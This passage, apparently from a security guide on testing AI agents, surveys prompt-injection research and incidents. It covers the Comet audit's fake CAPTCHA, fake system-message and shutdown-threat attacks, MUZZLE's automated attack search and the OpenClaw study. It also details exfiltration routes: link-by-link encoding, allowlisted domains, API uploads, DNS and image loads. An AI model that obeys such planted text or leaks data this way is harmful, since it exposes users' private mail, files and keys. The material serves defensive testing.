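In the supplier example, the stub returns the three calls that an obedient model would write: fetch the page, search the mailbox for the latest contract, and email it to an outside address. Everything else is the agent's real software, with the permissions it will have in use. If the email arrives, the path is open whichever model the company installs. If the code blocks the email, a deterministic control works for that recipient. One run per call is normally enough, because ordinary code gives the same result each time.

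Testers then vary the arguments. If the code allows only recipients inside the company, they can put an outside address in the copy field, or use an internal mailing list that has outside members. These variations take little compute because no model is involved. But a refusal shows only that the code blocks the calls in the script. Some attacks that TrustProbe confirmed reached a sensitive operation by a route that bypassed the approval rules, and a stub that never takes such a route won't reveal it.

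The stub has to return its calls at the point where the model's output enters the software. Testers who run the email function directly may skip the check they want to test. They should also switch off any classifiers and grant every approval request, since assumed compromise means treating those controls as having failed. Otherwise they may mistake a classifier's refusal for a refusal by the code. Developers can't easily run this test on tools hosted by the model's provider, because the provider's servers connect the model to the tool.

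### The live-model test

For the second test, testers write a hostile page, ask the agent an ordinary question about it, and watch what it does. If the damaging call goes through, the whole path works despite any classifiers and approval prompts that were switched on, and nobody can object that a real model would never make the call. If the agent ignores the page, testers have learned only that this text failed against this model. The same limit applies to the 720 failed attempts against Claude in auto mode.

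| Test | The damaging call goes through | The damaging call does not go through |
|---|---|---|
| Stub | No code stops this call, so the path is open with any model | Code stops this call with these arguments; other arguments and routes remain untested |
| Real model | The path works with at least one text and one model | This text failed in these runs; the path may still be open |

If the stub's call goes through but the real model ignores the page, only probabilistic controls protect the user. If the code blocks the stub's call but a hostile page still causes the harm, the reviewers missed a route and need to correct their drawing.

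An attack can also fail because the agent isn't capable enough to carry it out. Testers can check this by asking for the damaging action directly as the user. The benchmark AgentDojo does this for its attackers' goals, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026). If the agent can't complete the action for its user, a failed attack is no evidence that it resists hostile text. A more capable model might complete both the user's request and the attack.

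### A safe set-up

An attack that succeeds in a live-model test does real harm unless the agent runs with accounts that exist only for testing. In *LivePI*, Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026) tested OpenClaw, an agent that can read mail, join group chats and run commands. They installed it on a virtual machine with test accounts for Gmail, WhatsApp, Slack and Telegram. For an attack meant to steal cryptocurrency, they gave the agent a real wallet with a small balance and had the attacker ask for 0.0001 SOL.

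The private data should be invented but easy to recognise. In one set of tests, before each run, a script restored a made-up user's files, including a bank statement, travel plans and a working key for a test wallet. Testers can also plant a different random code in each file, so they can tell which file a leaked code came from. An agent may encode the data before sending it, so testers also need to search for encoded versions.

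The attack should send its data to a server or mailbox that the testers own and that logs what arrives. The log is better evidence than the agent's final answer, which may not mention the transfer. Testers also have to keep other people's agents away from the hostile page. Zhao and colleagues posted theirs publicly on GitHub Gist, a service for sharing text and code, and deleted the posts after the runs.

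Testers should define success before the first run. Otherwise they may count a run as successful when the agent merely quotes the hostile text, or explain away a near miss. In *MUZZLE*, Syros, Rose and colleagues let testers attach an automatic check to each attacker's goal. If the goal is to delete a code repository, the check requests the repository's page and looks for the words "Not Found". Zhao's team counted an attack as successful only if the hostile text had affected the agent's behaviour and the attacker's goal had been achieved. The first condition excludes harm from the agent's own mistakes. A language model, GPT-5.3, judged each run, and the team also inspected any sent mail, transaction records or security settings that the attacker's goal would have changed. The team acknowledges that the judge may be biased, partly because one of the tested models belongs to the same family.

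The same attack can succeed in one run and fail in the next. *MUZZLE* ran each attack goal five times, while Zhao's team did not repeat its runs. Even five independent failures prove little, since the calculation used for the 720 failed attempts puts the upper limit on the true success rate at about 45%. Testers also have to restore the accounts, files and saved memory between runs, because text left over from one attack may influence the next.

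### The audit of Comet

Perplexity hired Trail of Bits to audit its Comet browser before launch. The audit took place in April 2025, and Trail of Bits published its account in February 2026. Comet's sidebar assistant can read the open page, search the browsing history and operate the browser much as a person would.

Trail of Bits first divided the product into two trust zones, fewer than the four in the scheme it published in January 2026. The user's machine held the browser profiles, cookies and browsing data, and Perplexity's servers held the chat and agent sessions. The testers then treated each of the assistant's tools, including those for fetching pages, controlling the browser and searching the history, as a data path between the zones. Judging by this map, a hostile page could use these tools to take data from sites where the user was logged in, or to act there in the user's name.

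To test this, the team used four kinds of deception:

- **Summarisation instructions:** the page gave directions for summarising it, which the assistant often followed because the user had asked for a summary.
- **Fake security mechanisms:** the page presented its instructions as part of a safety check, such as a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep out automated visitors.
- **Fake system instructions:** the page formatted its text to look as if it came from the product's developers.
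- **Fake user requests:** the page formatted its text to look like a message from the user.

The last two exploit a model's difficulty in identifying who wrote its input. The team combined the four techniques into five working demonstrations. In each, the user asked the assistant to summarize a page the attacker controlled, and the assistant sent the user's Gmail content to the testers' server.

| Demonstration | Techniques | What happened |
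|---|---|---|
| Fake CAPTCHA | Fake security mechanism | The assistant had to copy text from a "detection page", which redirected it to Gmail |
| Page in fragments | Summarisation instructions | The assistant had to fetch three pieces of the page and combine them; the first piece redirected it to Gmail |
| Fragments with a threat | Summarisation and fake system instructions | The same attack, with a warning that the assistant might be shut down for poor performance |
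| Security validator | Fake security mechanism and fake system instructions | The assistant had to submit pages for validation before summarising them, and one page redirected it to Gmail |
| User impersonation | Fake user request and summarisation instructions | One page claimed that the user had authorised sharing data with the attacker's site; a second page sent the assistant to Gmail |

The threat worked only because the testers had accidentally misspelled several words. When they corrected the spelling, the assistant recognised the warning as fraudulent. A company that had tried only the corrected version would have recorded a failed attack, which is a good reason to give little weight to one failed live-model test.

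For a design review, the five demonstrations are variations on one path, from a hostile page through the user's mail to an outside server. Training the model to recognise fake CAPTCHAs would not have addressed the other four. In four of the demonstrations, the assistant requested an address on the attacker's site and was redirected to Gmail, so a check of only the requested address would have missed it. Testers can have the stub request an address that redirects and see whether the code checks the final destination.

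The audit led to five recommendations for companies that build AI into their products:

1. Map the system's trust boundaries and data flows before deployment.
2. Treat system instructions, user input and external content as separate levels of trust, with different validation rules.
3. Attack the system regularly with a library of techniques, including social engineering, attacks in several steps and attempts to gain extra permissions.
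4. Give the agent only the permissions it needs, then check what it can actually reach.
5. Validate, clean and monitor the text that reaches the model, as with any other untrusted input.

Under assumed compromise, restricting permissions does the most, because developers can only partly separate the levels of trust inside the model.

Trail of Bits does not report how many attempts each demonstration took or how often it worked. Those figures matter little for showing that the path was open, but without them readers can't use the audit to estimate how likely an attack on Comet was. The audit also describes Comet as it was before launch. Perplexity's security lead, Kyle Polley, says the work helped the company find and close the gaps before release.

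### Searching for attacks automatically

The Comet testers wrote their attacks by hand, which takes skill and time. *MUZZLE*, built by researchers at Northeastern University and Mozilla, automates this work for browsing agents. Its testers supply an ordinary user task, the login details the agent needs, and a list of goals for the attacker. The system then works in three phases:

1. **Reconnaissance.** It runs the agent on the ordinary task and records every page element the agent reads. It ranks the places where an attacker could write, favouring those that the agent will see, that need few privileges and that have room for a long text. It also runs each attacker's goal as a task of its own, to learn which steps it takes.
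2. **Attack synthesis.** It puts a placeholder in the best place and runs the agent again to see how the surrounding text will look to the model. It then tries different hostile texts in that position, querying the model alone, until one makes the model depart from its task.
3. **Reflection.** It runs the whole agent with the chosen text in place. If the agent read the text but ignored it, the system writes a new one. If the text was cut off or never reached the model, it tries the next place on the list.

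All of this happens in The Zoo, a closed set of imitation websites that the software can reset between runs. A typical successful search took about 15 minutes.

The main test used GPT-4o in the Browser Use agent, with five runs for each of 11 combinations of user task and attacker's goal. The agent began to pursue the attacker's goal in 43 of the 55 runs and completed it in 18. It often changed course partway through. When the goal was to delete the user's forum account, it started in all five runs but finished in only one. When the goal was to install an eavesdropping webhook, a setting that would report a repository's activity to the attacker, it started in four of the five runs and never finished. The researchers attribute the webhook failures to the long form the agent had to fill in, so a more capable agent might well succeed.

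Some attacks crossed from one site to another. In two runs out of five, a reply to a classified ad led the agent to log in to a separate database and delete a table of orders. In another attack, a comment on a software project led the agent to delete the user's account on an unrelated forum. The agent used stored login details for sites that had nothing to do with the user's request. Reviewers who draw a separate diagram for each website could easily miss these paths.

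The team also tested Agent-E, in which one model plans the work and another operates the browser. The planner was harder to deceive because it never read the page, but it learned only whether each step had succeeded, so it couldn't notice that the other model was working for the attacker. Agent-E added an unauthorised collaborator to a repository in four runs out of five, compared with two for Browser Use. Five runs are too few to rank the designs, but any agent built this way has the same weakness.

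*MUZZLE*'s most useful result for testers comes from replacing parts of its system with simpler methods. Hostile text in randomly chosen places never worked. Text in the title of a software issue didn't work either, because every version was too long for the field. Even in the best places, plain instructions and a stock template failed in all five runs, while the texts *MUZZLE* developed succeeded in two. A failed attack may therefore only mean that the testers chose the wrong place or wording.

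Syros and colleagues report 44 distinct attacks, but this equals the number of successful runs across all their experiments, so it includes several successes against the same goal. In a separate comparison, their texts succeeded in 86.7% of runs and an older benchmark's template in 20%. The team chose goals that *MUZZLE* had already achieved, which favours it in the comparison. The models are also old, and none of the agents had dedicated injection defences.

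The team checked afterwards whether nine existing detectors would have recognised the attacks. The detector that caught the most flagged 89.5% of the pages containing an attack, but it also flagged 98.2% of the clean pages. None of the others caught more than about a third of the attacks.

### Comparing the ways in

A fetched page is only one source, and an agent that resists hostile pages may obey the same instruction from somewhere else. The OpenClaw study measured this difference. Zhao's team combined seven entry points with 12 ways of presenting an attack and five attacker's goals: stealing wallet information, disabling the firewall and automatic updates, running a downloaded script, forwarding a summary of private mail, and transferring cryptocurrency. Not every combination was feasible, which left 169 cases. The table gives the attack success rate for each model:

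| Entry point | Cases | Claude Opus 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 | GPT-5.3-Codex | GLM-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group chats (three services) | 15 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Email | 50 | 2% | 6% | 20% | 6% | 12% |
| Local document | 50 | 0% | 12% | 34% | 50% | 30% |
| Linked code repository | 4 | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Web page (Gist) | 50 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 20% |
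| All cases | 169 | 10.7% | 16.6% | 27.2% | 27.8% | 29.6% |

The group-chat attacks always worked, and the team found a likely reason in OpenClaw's code. The software labelled messages from anyone in the group as coming from the user, while it labelled mail and web pages as tool results. A stranger's messages therefore reached the model with the user's authority. Reviewers could have found the labelling problem by tracing the path from the chat into the context, without running any attacks.

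In the repository attacks, the hostile code ran as soon as the agent imported the package, so the model didn't have to obey any planted instruction. The four cases show that this path exists, but they are too few to estimate a rate.

The web page was the weakest entry point, with no successes against four of the five models. This result is reassuring but limited, because the team used ten fixed templates and did not adapt them to each model. Even if the 50 cases were independent, no successes in 50 would leave an upper limit of about 6% on the success rate. Fifteen of Claude Opus 4.6's 18 failures were in group chats, so its total depends heavily on how many chat cases the team included.

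The team then added a filter for incoming text and a gate that checks each tool call before it runs. The gate applies fixed rules to the call and its arguments, then allows the call, blocks it or sends it to a person for review. With seven rules written for this environment, no attack on GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded. On ordinary work, the gate interrupted nine of 899 tool calls. The researchers caution that they aimed the rules at the attacks in their own test and that the result doesn't establish general protection. The result also depends partly on a person making the right decision about calls sent for review.

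A stub would have tested this gate more thoroughly. Without the defence, GPT-5.3-Codex carried out the attack in 46 of the 169 cases. In most of the other 123, it probably never attempted the damaging call, so the gate had nothing to stop. A stub could have sent every damaging call directly to the gate, in every variation the testers could think of, and shown which ones the rules missed.

### What benchmarks can say about one design

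Published benchmarks are much easier to run than tests built for a particular product, but they test a different agent. *InjecAgent*, an early example from 2024, did not run a complete agent. The researchers gave the model a prepared tool result and examined what it tried to do next, for at most two steps. The field an attacker could write in contained only the attacker's instruction, without the ordinary text that would surround it on a real page.

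Its results are still useful for deciding what to test first. Zhan and colleagues found that an attack's success depended more on the user's task and the accompanying tool result than on what the attacker asked for. Attacks also worked more often in fields that could contain almost anything, such as the body of a tweet, than in narrow ones, such as the name of a calendar event. A web page can also contain almost anything, so it resembles the first kind of field.

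AgentDojo made the test more realistic by running the agent through whole tasks in simulated email, banking, travel and team-chat systems. It pairs ordinary tasks with attackers' goals in more than 900 combinations, then uses code to check whether, for example, money has moved. But its standard attacks are fixed, and *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) criticises the leading benchmarks for relying on templates that never adapt to what the agent does. Newer models may also have been trained on the best-known templates, so a low attack success rate may only reflect that training.

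Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) found that only six of AgentDojo's 97 user tasks required the agent to change its plan because of something it read. Their successor benchmark, *AgentDyn*, has 60 tasks that all require this, and it includes helpful instructions from third parties, such as a checkout page that asks the shopper to log in. CaMeL, the defence that fixes the plan in advance, stopped every attack on these tasks but completed none of them. An attack success rate of zero can therefore mean that the agent completed no tasks.

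*AgentDyn* places its hostile web text in advertising banners because it treats it as unrealistic for an attacker to control the main text of an honest person's site. That's sensible for measuring everyday risk. Reviewers who ask what an attacker could do with their own page should put the text anywhere on it, since the attacker controls the whole page.

The other successor, *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026), adapts its attacks by using a language model to rewrite each hostile text over six rounds, guided only by how often the previous versions succeeded. PIGuard, a filter for injected instructions, stopped all of the fixed attacks on an agent running GPT-4o mini, but 28.0% got through after the rewriting. With Claude Haiku 4.5, only 0.3% of the fixed attacks succeeded even without a defence, so any defence added to that model would have looked excellent against them.

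Attacks also succeeded more often when the user's request was vague. On GPT-4o mini with no defence, fixed attacks succeeded in 87.5% of cases where the user left the choice of action to the content, as in a request to do everything on an online to-do list. For two kinds of more specific request, the rates were 63.9% and 43.3%. Live-model tests should therefore include the vaguest request users are likely to make, since a precise one may make the agent look safer than it is.

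These scores can't show whether a path in one company's design is open. The benchmarks don't include the company's mail tool, its permissions or its limit on recipients, and their attackers may never attempt the call that the reviewers fear. Companies can still use the methods. The search in *AutoDojo* works for any goal that an attacker can express as text in a tool result, and the only feedback it requires is whether each attempt succeeded. Testers could connect it to their own test accounts and set sending the email with the contract as the goal. They would have to write the success check themselves, because a general benchmark doesn't specify which recipients are allowed to see the contract.

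## Which outbound channels do reviews miss?

Testers can try only the outbound channels they think of. Several companies have restricted where their agents could send data, but researchers still got data out, usually through a tool that looked read-only or a destination that looked safe.

### Choosing between links

Claude's chat app can fetch web pages with a tool called `web_fetch`. Paul (2026) explains in *The Memory Heist* that the app also adds a summary of the user's recent conversations to each new one. The context therefore contains private data before Claude calls any tool.

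Anthropic had foreseen the simplest way to steal that data, which is to put instructions on a hostile page for the agent to open an address containing the user's name. A deterministic control let the tool open an address only if it appeared in the user's message, in web search results, or as a link on a page the tool had already fetched. When Paul asked Claude to visit an address on his own server that ended in his name, the request failed.

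The gap was in the links, because a page's owner decides which ones it contains. Paul made a page with one link for each letter of the alphabet and one for a hyphen. Each link led to another page with the same choices, which his server generated on request. Claude followed ten links in turn, to `/a`, `/ay`, `/ayu` and so on, and Paul could see each choice in his server's log, where they spelled out "ayush-paul". Claude never had to write an address of its own, because it only chose from the links on each page.

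If every page has *n* links and the agent makes *k* choices, those choices can send the server any one of *n*ᵏ different messages. With 27 links and ten choices, that is about 200 trillion. An attacker who wants one particular fact may need only a single request. For example, a page with a link for each of 1,000 large employers could reveal where the user works.

Paul still had to get Claude to cooperate, so he disguised the site as a coffee shop with a security check. According to Willison (2026), in *How I tricked Claude into leaking your deepest, darkest secrets*, the site showed the false check only to visitors that identified themselves as Claude's fetching tool, so someone inspecting it in an ordinary browser would not have seen it. Paul obtained his own name, employer and home city. A reviewer could have found the gap without the disguise by replacing Claude with a stub that follows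 links in a chosen order.

Anthropic then stopped the tool from following links on pages it had fetched. The company paid Paul no bounty, saying it had already found the problem internally.

The rule that left this gap had been public for ten months. Willison (2025), in *Claude API*, quoted it when the tool launched and pointed out a different weakness. Many applications paste strangers' text into the user's message, so the rule allows any address in that text. After an experiment with the chat app, he concluded that "you can't use that tool as a data exfiltration mechanism", because Claude couldn't open an address it had constructed. Although he is among the most persistent critics of agent security, he overlooked that an agent could leak data through its choice of which links to open.

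Anthropic's developer documentation, *Web fetch tool*, warned that some risk remained and suggested limiting the number of fetches. A limit of five would leave four choices of link after the opening page, enough for about 530,000 possible messages with Paul's 27 links. With 1,000 links on each page, a trillion messages would again be possible.

Developers who use the tool through Anthropic's API may have to make the repair themselves. Anthropic's *網頁擷取工具*, a newer, Chinese-language edition of the documentation, still lists addresses from earlier fetches among those the tool accepts by default, though developers can switch them off with a setting. The same page also lists addresses from the results of tools that run in the developer's own application. If one of those tools runs code, the model could write an address, have the code print it, and then fetch it, which defeats the original limit.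 Developers have to exclude that tool's results explicitly.

A model that can't follow links still chooses which search result to open. An attacker who got several pages into the results of one search could learn something from that choice, though this would be much harder to arrange.

### Allowed destinations that outsiders can use

Many developers let an agent contact only the domains on a list. The list keeps data from attackers only if they can't receive anything at those domains. PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* describes one case in which they could, and Willison, in *45 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”*, summarises it along with three others:

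| Product | Limit | Why the destination was unsafe | What the attack targeted | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Antigravity, a code editor (November 2025) | The browser tool could open only listed domains | The default list included webhook.site, where anyone can log incoming requests | Cloud-service keys and pieces of code | Google listed such leaks as a known issue it was working to fix |
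| Salesforce Agentforce, an agent for sales staff (September 2025) | The screen could load images only from listed domains | One listed domain had expired, and the researchers registered it | Email addresses of sales leads | Salesforce corrected the list and stopped the agent from generating links to untrusted domains |
| Superhuman, an email app (January 2026) | The screen could load images only from listed domains | The list included docs.google.com, where anyone can create a form | Contents of dozens of emails | Superhuman issued a fix |
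| Claude Cowork, an agent for office work (January 2026) | Code ran in a virtual machine that could reach few domains | Anyone with an Anthropic account can store files through Anthropic's API | A loan estimate with partial social security numbers | Anthropic was reportedly updating the virtual machine |

In the Cowork case, hostile text in a document the user had uploaded led the agent to send a file to Anthropic's API with the attacker's key. The key determined whose account received the file, but the limit checked only the domain. No step required the user's approval. PromptArmor used Claude Haiku, a smaller model, for this demonstration. In a second test, it extracted customer records through the same channel with Opus 4.5.

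Johann Rehberger described this channel in *Claude Pirate*, on his blog Embrace The Red, before Cowork existed. PromptArmor says that Anthropic acknowledged his report but did not fix the problem. TechNadu's *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection* reported that Anthropic was changing the virtual machine to restrict file access. In March 2026, Oasis Security's *Claude.ai Prompt Injection to Data Exfiltration* described the same upload route in the chat app. According to TechRadar's *Three high-risk AI vulnerabilities discovered in Claude.ai*, Anthropic had by then blocked the entry point Oasis used but was still working on the upload route.

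Removing the domain from the list may not be possible, because the address an agent contacts to run its model can also store files. Help Net Security's *Stolen Claude API keys can turn Claude Code into a remote-controlled implant* (2026) describes a lab attack that illustrates this. A stricter list may not help much either if some tools don't use it. Cloud Security Alliance's *Top 6 Claude Cowork Security Risks to Watch* notes that Cowork's web search and web fetch tools bypass its network controls entirely. Anthropic documents this, but the Alliance considers it easy to miss.

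In the Antigravity case, a web page posing as an integration guide contained the hostile text in tiny type. The attack also got around a second limit, a project setting that blocked Antigravity's file-reading tools from opening the file containing the keys. The model read the file with a shell command instead, which the setting didn't cover. A reviewer who had checked only the file-reading tools would have recorded the keys as unreachable.

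Agentforce and Superhuman both relied on a content security policy, a list of the sites from which a page may load images and other content. The attack on Agentforce began with an entry in a public form for potential customers. When a salesperson later asked the agent about that entry, its answer included an image whose URL contained the leads' email addresses. The policy didn't block the image because its domain was still on the list, although Salesforce no longer owned that domain. The list, like the permissions of Hardy's compiler, had become unsafe without any change to the code that relied on it.

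Superhuman's list included docs.google.com, which Google does own. But Google Forms runs on that domain and saves data sent in a web address. When the app tried to load an "image" from the attacker's form, it submitted the user's emails to the attacker.

Code can also compare an address with the list incorrectly. According to Sonatype's *CVE-2026-24052*, Claude Code once checked only whether an address started with a trusted domain. An attacker could have registered a domain such as `modelcontextprotocol.io.example.com`, which starts with a trusted domain but belongs to whoever owns `example.com`. Anthropic corrected this in version 1.0.111. The company's `web_fetch` documentation warns of a similar problem with letters from other alphabets, such as a Cyrillic "а" that looks identical to the Latin one. It also notes that allowing a domain allows all its subdomains, which matters if the domain's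 owner gives subdomains to customers.

### Tools that don't look outbound

A September 2025 attack sent out a client list through Notion's web search tool. Such a tool can receive full web addresses, not only search terms as was assumed. Code that rejects addresses in queries would close that channel, but ordinary search terms can also carry data.

Trail of Bits showed that a browsing agent can leak private data through a search query. The testers had the agent search Google for private data together with some very rare words. They could then read the query in Google Search Console, a service that shows website owners which searches their pages appeared in. The agent contacted only Google, so a list of allowed domains that included Google would have permitted the request.

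The testers also got data out through the domain name system (DNS), which computers use to look up a website's numerical address. They had the agent open a nonexistent address such as `leaked-data.wikipedia.org`. Wikipedia was on the list of allowed domains, and the lookup contained the whole name, including the private data, so no page had to load. This channel is harder to exploit than the others because the attacker must also be able to observe the user's network traffic, and the lookups must be unencrypted. Trail of Bits reports no fix for either channel.

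A message to the user can be an outbound channel too. In May 2026, Willison described an attack on Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, which could email its own user without approval, presumably because a message that went to nobody new seemed safe. But the message could contain images from outside servers, which the user's mail program would request when the user opened it. An attacker could leak private data by putting it in an image's address. The most valuable data was a type of link from OneDrive, Microsoft's file storage, that lets anyone download a file without logging in, so even a short link could give away a large file. Willison doesn't mention a fix.

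The user's mail program sends the request for the image, possibly hours after the agent has finished. Limiting the agent's network access would not stop the request, and a tester who watched only the agent's traffic would see no leak. In the stub test, someone therefore has to open every message and document the agent produces, using the same program that users will.

### Link previews and data in pieces

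Like chat services, some agents build a preview of a page as soon as its address appears in the conversation. *Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) examines these previews mainly as a route for hostile text to reach the agent. The page's title and description enter the context automatically, and a hostile instruction in them can lead the agent to send data out with another tool. A reviewer who looks for sources of hostile text only among the tools the model calls would miss previews.

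The researchers, who work at eBay, built an agent on qwen2.5:7b, a small model, and gave it automatic previews, a tool for web requests and a secret in its context. The user always asked for a summary of a page, which the agent reached either directly or through redirects. The page's title, description, body or link text contained a hostile instruction to send the secret, either in one request or in four pieces. The team ran each of the 16 combinations 30 times.

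In 423 of the 480 runs (88.1%), the agent contacted the attacker's server. In 95% of those runs, the answer to the user looked harmless, so checking the agent's answers would have missed nearly all the attacks. The agent never contacted that server in 120 runs with harmless pages.

Splitting the secret made the attack less reliable but harder to spot. The agent contacted the server in 238 of 240 runs when it was to send the whole secret at once, and in 185 of 240 when it was to send pieces. The first request contained recognisable private data 96.7% of the time when the secret was sent whole, and 26.3% of the time when it was split. A filter that looks for complete passwords or keys would probably miss a four-character fragment. The attacker received the full secret in fewer than 185 of the split runs, because the study counted a run as soon as any request arrived, even if other pieces never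 did.

These rates are weak evidence about commercial agents. Lan's team deliberately favoured the attacker by using a minimal system prompt and leaving the secret in plain view. They argue that more capable models could be more vulnerable because they follow instructions better, but the team didn't test any. In other tests, attacks on recent Claude models had low success rates, which is evidence against that argument.

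The study compared several defences against the simplest version of the attack, with 30 runs each. A system prompt that told the model never to obey web content lowered the attack's success rate from 100% to 66.7%, and marking the page as untrusted data had no effect. A list of allowed domains blocked every request, but the attacker's domain was not on the list, so the result shows only that the code enforced it. The researchers acknowledge that attackers can use compromised sites, or trusted sites that redirect visitors. A filter for suspicious addresses also blocked every request, but one of the words it looked for was "collect", which appears in the study's own example of an attack address.

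### Questions for each tool and destination

Published cases can help reviewers find questions to ask, but they don't give a failure rate, because researchers publish the attacks that work and nobody counts the limits that held. Companies may also repair gaps without announcing them. Google made data leaks through Antigravity's browser agent ineligible for rewards while it worked on them, which gives researchers less reason to report new ones. Anthropic's products come up often here, possibly only because more people examine them or because Anthropic documents its limits in more detail. Most of the cases are demonstrations on researchers' own data, so they don't show how often criminals use these channels.

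For every tool that appears to be read-only, reviewers can ask:

- **What can the model choose?** This includes the address and the search terms, but also which link to follow, and in what order.
- **Who can see the request?** Besides the server that receives it, this may include people on the same network or the owner of a page that appears in search results.
- **Will any program load something from the output later?** Mail programs, document viewers and chat services may all request an image or build a preview.
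- **Can another tool make the model's own text acceptable?** A limit on constructed addresses fails if the model can get a second tool to print one.

For every allowed destination, the questions are different:

- **Can a stranger receive data there?** An account, a form or a public log is enough.
- **Whose credentials does the request carry?** If the model can supply a different key, the data may go to someone else's account.
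- **Who owns the domain today?** Someone also has to be responsible for noticing when a registration lapses.
- **How does the code compare addresses?** Reviewers should try subdomains, lookalike names and redirects.
- **Which tools ignore the list?** A search tool that runs on the provider's servers may never pass through the developer's network controls.

In the supplier example, suppose the developer removes the email tool and allows the agent to fetch pages only from the supplier's domain. The agent could still send a sentence from the contract to that site by including it in a URL it fetches. An attacker who works at the supplier, or who has broken into its server, could then read the sentence in the server's log. The request seems harmless only if the supplier is honest and the attacker has tampered with nothing but the page.

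## When does a path count as closed?

A path from a hostile page to a damaging call counts as closed when a deterministic control blocks every route to that call. A probabilistic control, such as a classifier or a person's approval, only makes the call less likely, so the path stays open and reviewers have to record the harm the call could still cause as residual risk.

Most of the difficulty is in covering every route. In the supplier example, if the email code refuses outside addresses, the agent can no longer email the contract to a stranger, but it can still put the contract's text into a web address and fetch that address. Reviewers can call the disclosure path closed only after dealing with the email tool, the fetch tool and anything else that sends data out.

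The strict design rule that Willison quotes, that untrusted input must be unable to trigger harmful actions, comes from *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025). The paper applies the rule to the agent's answers as well as its tool calls, because an answer can contain a link that leaks data or text that misleads another agent.

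### Limits in ordinary code, and what they cost

Every deterministic control takes something away from the user. These are the main ones, applied to the supplier example:

| Control | What it stops | What stays open | What the user loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the email tool | Emailing the contract | Leaking it through a web address | Sending any mail |
| Limit the agent's credentials to one mail folder | Reading a contract kept elsewhere | Leaking anything in that folder | Answers that need the rest of the mailbox |
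| Fix the recipients in code | Mail to strangers | A false payment request to a colleague | Mail to new contacts |
| Fix the sites the agent can contact | Requests to the attacker's own server | Listed sites where a stranger can receive data | Research on unfamiliar sites |
| Run the browser without the user's logins | Using the user's webmail through the browser | Leaking data already in the context | Tasks that need the user's accounts |
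| Split the work between sessions | Hostile text and private mail meeting in one context | Whatever one session passes to the next | Results that don't fit a fixed format |

Trail of Bits recommends running the agent's tools in a separate browser or a minimal sandboxed one, with no access to the user's cookies, history or stored data. This prevents both the silent login and the theft of data from other sites. Developers can restore some convenience by asking users to log in again inside the agent's browser, but the agent then regains access to that account. Trail of Bits also suggests replacing a general browsing tool with one tool per service, such as a dedicated Gmail tool. An agent might need dozens of these and would still handle unusual sites poorly.

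Narrower access can remove a source as well as a sink. In one of Beurer-Kellner's case studies, a booking assistant has to check when its user is free. If the calendar tool returns only the free time slots, the agent never reads the event descriptions, where a stranger could have written instructions.

Some limits reduce the harm without closing the path. Willison recommends that any cloud-service keys a coding agent can see belong to test accounts with strict spending limits. An attacker can still steal such a key but can't do much with it.

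When developers split the work between sessions, they have to control what passes from one to the next. For example, one session could read the supplier's page and return the price, and ordinary code could check that the result is a number. A fresh session that never sees the page could then email the price to a colleague. If the first session could return a sentence instead, that sentence could contain a hostile instruction. The drawback of allowing only a number is that the colleague won't hear about a delivery condition that appears next to the price.

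### Lockdown Mode

OpenAI has combined several of these limits in one ChatGPT setting, Lockdown Mode. *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced it for organisations in February, and OpenAI began extending it to personal accounts in June. In this mode, ChatGPT reads only stored copies of web pages, so browsing sends no live requests outside OpenAI's network. The attack in which Claude spelled out a name by choosing links should fail here, because the attacker's server would have no requests to log.

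According to OpenAI's help page *Lockdown Mode*, the setting also disables deep research, agent mode and file downloads, and limits the display of images. Users may get outdated search results or none at all. Hostile text in a stored page or an uploaded file can still make an answer wrong. Memory still works, and Codex keeps its existing network access.

Connected apps are the largest remaining gap for companies. Lockdown Mode does not automatically disable every app in company-managed workspaces, so administrators have to decide which ones to allow. OpenAI advises them not to enable an app's write actions unless they can confirm that an attacker couldn't see the effects. Reviewers would also ask whether an attacker could see the effects of a call to any allowed destination.

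OpenAI says that Lockdown Mode "deterministically disables" certain tools, but that it doesn't guarantee that data cannot leak. Both statements can be true, because the code may block a listed tool every time while an enabled app or an unforeseen combination of features provides another route. Reviewers therefore still have to check which routes a control covers, even if it always blocks the tools it lists.

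### A same-origin rule for agents

Trail of Bits proposes a more flexible limit, based on the same-origin policy in browsers. An origin is, roughly, one website. The agent's software would keep a list of the origins of all pages and attachments in the context, counting each file as a separate origin. The list would determine which requests the agent could make:

| Origins in the context | Requests allowed |
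|---|---|
| None | Any |
| One | Only to that origin |
| Several | None |

When there are several origins, the software can't determine which one influenced the model's output, so it blocks everything. Web search counts as several origins because its results come from many sites, and the agent could use it only while the list is empty.

In the supplier example, the agent could contact only the supplier's site after fetching the page. If the developers counted the mailbox as an origin, the search for the contract would fail, and the contract would never enter the context.

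The rule would also block a lot of ordinary work. An agent that had opened one supplier's page couldn't open a competitor's page to compare prices. Under a strict reading, an agent could search the web but not open any of the results, because its context would already contain several origins. Developers could start a new session for each site, but they would need a safe way to combine the answers.

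The rule has a gap when the single origin belongs to the attacker. If the user has pasted a contract into the chat, the agent could still send the contract's terms to the attacker's site in a web address, because pasted text has no origin. Saved memory creates the same problem. Developers could count the user's text and memory as a separate origin, but an agent with either in its context could then hardly browse at all.

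A site can also contain text from many people. A hostile Instagram message and the user's private messages have the same origin, so the rule wouldn't stop the agent from sending one user's data to another through Instagram. Trail of Bits presents the rule as a long-term idea that needs further research and has published no test of how much useful work an agent could do under it.

### Keeping page text from choosing actions

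These limits all restrict what an agent can do after it has read a hostile page. Developers can also keep the page's text from ever reaching the model that chooses the actions. Beurer-Kellner et al. describe six such designs and apply them to ten example products.

The simplest design is the action selector. The model translates the user's request into one of a fixed set of actions and never sees the results, so a fetched page can't influence it. A customer service bot could work this way if it only had to send people links to their orders or to the right settings page, but it couldn't summarise a web page.

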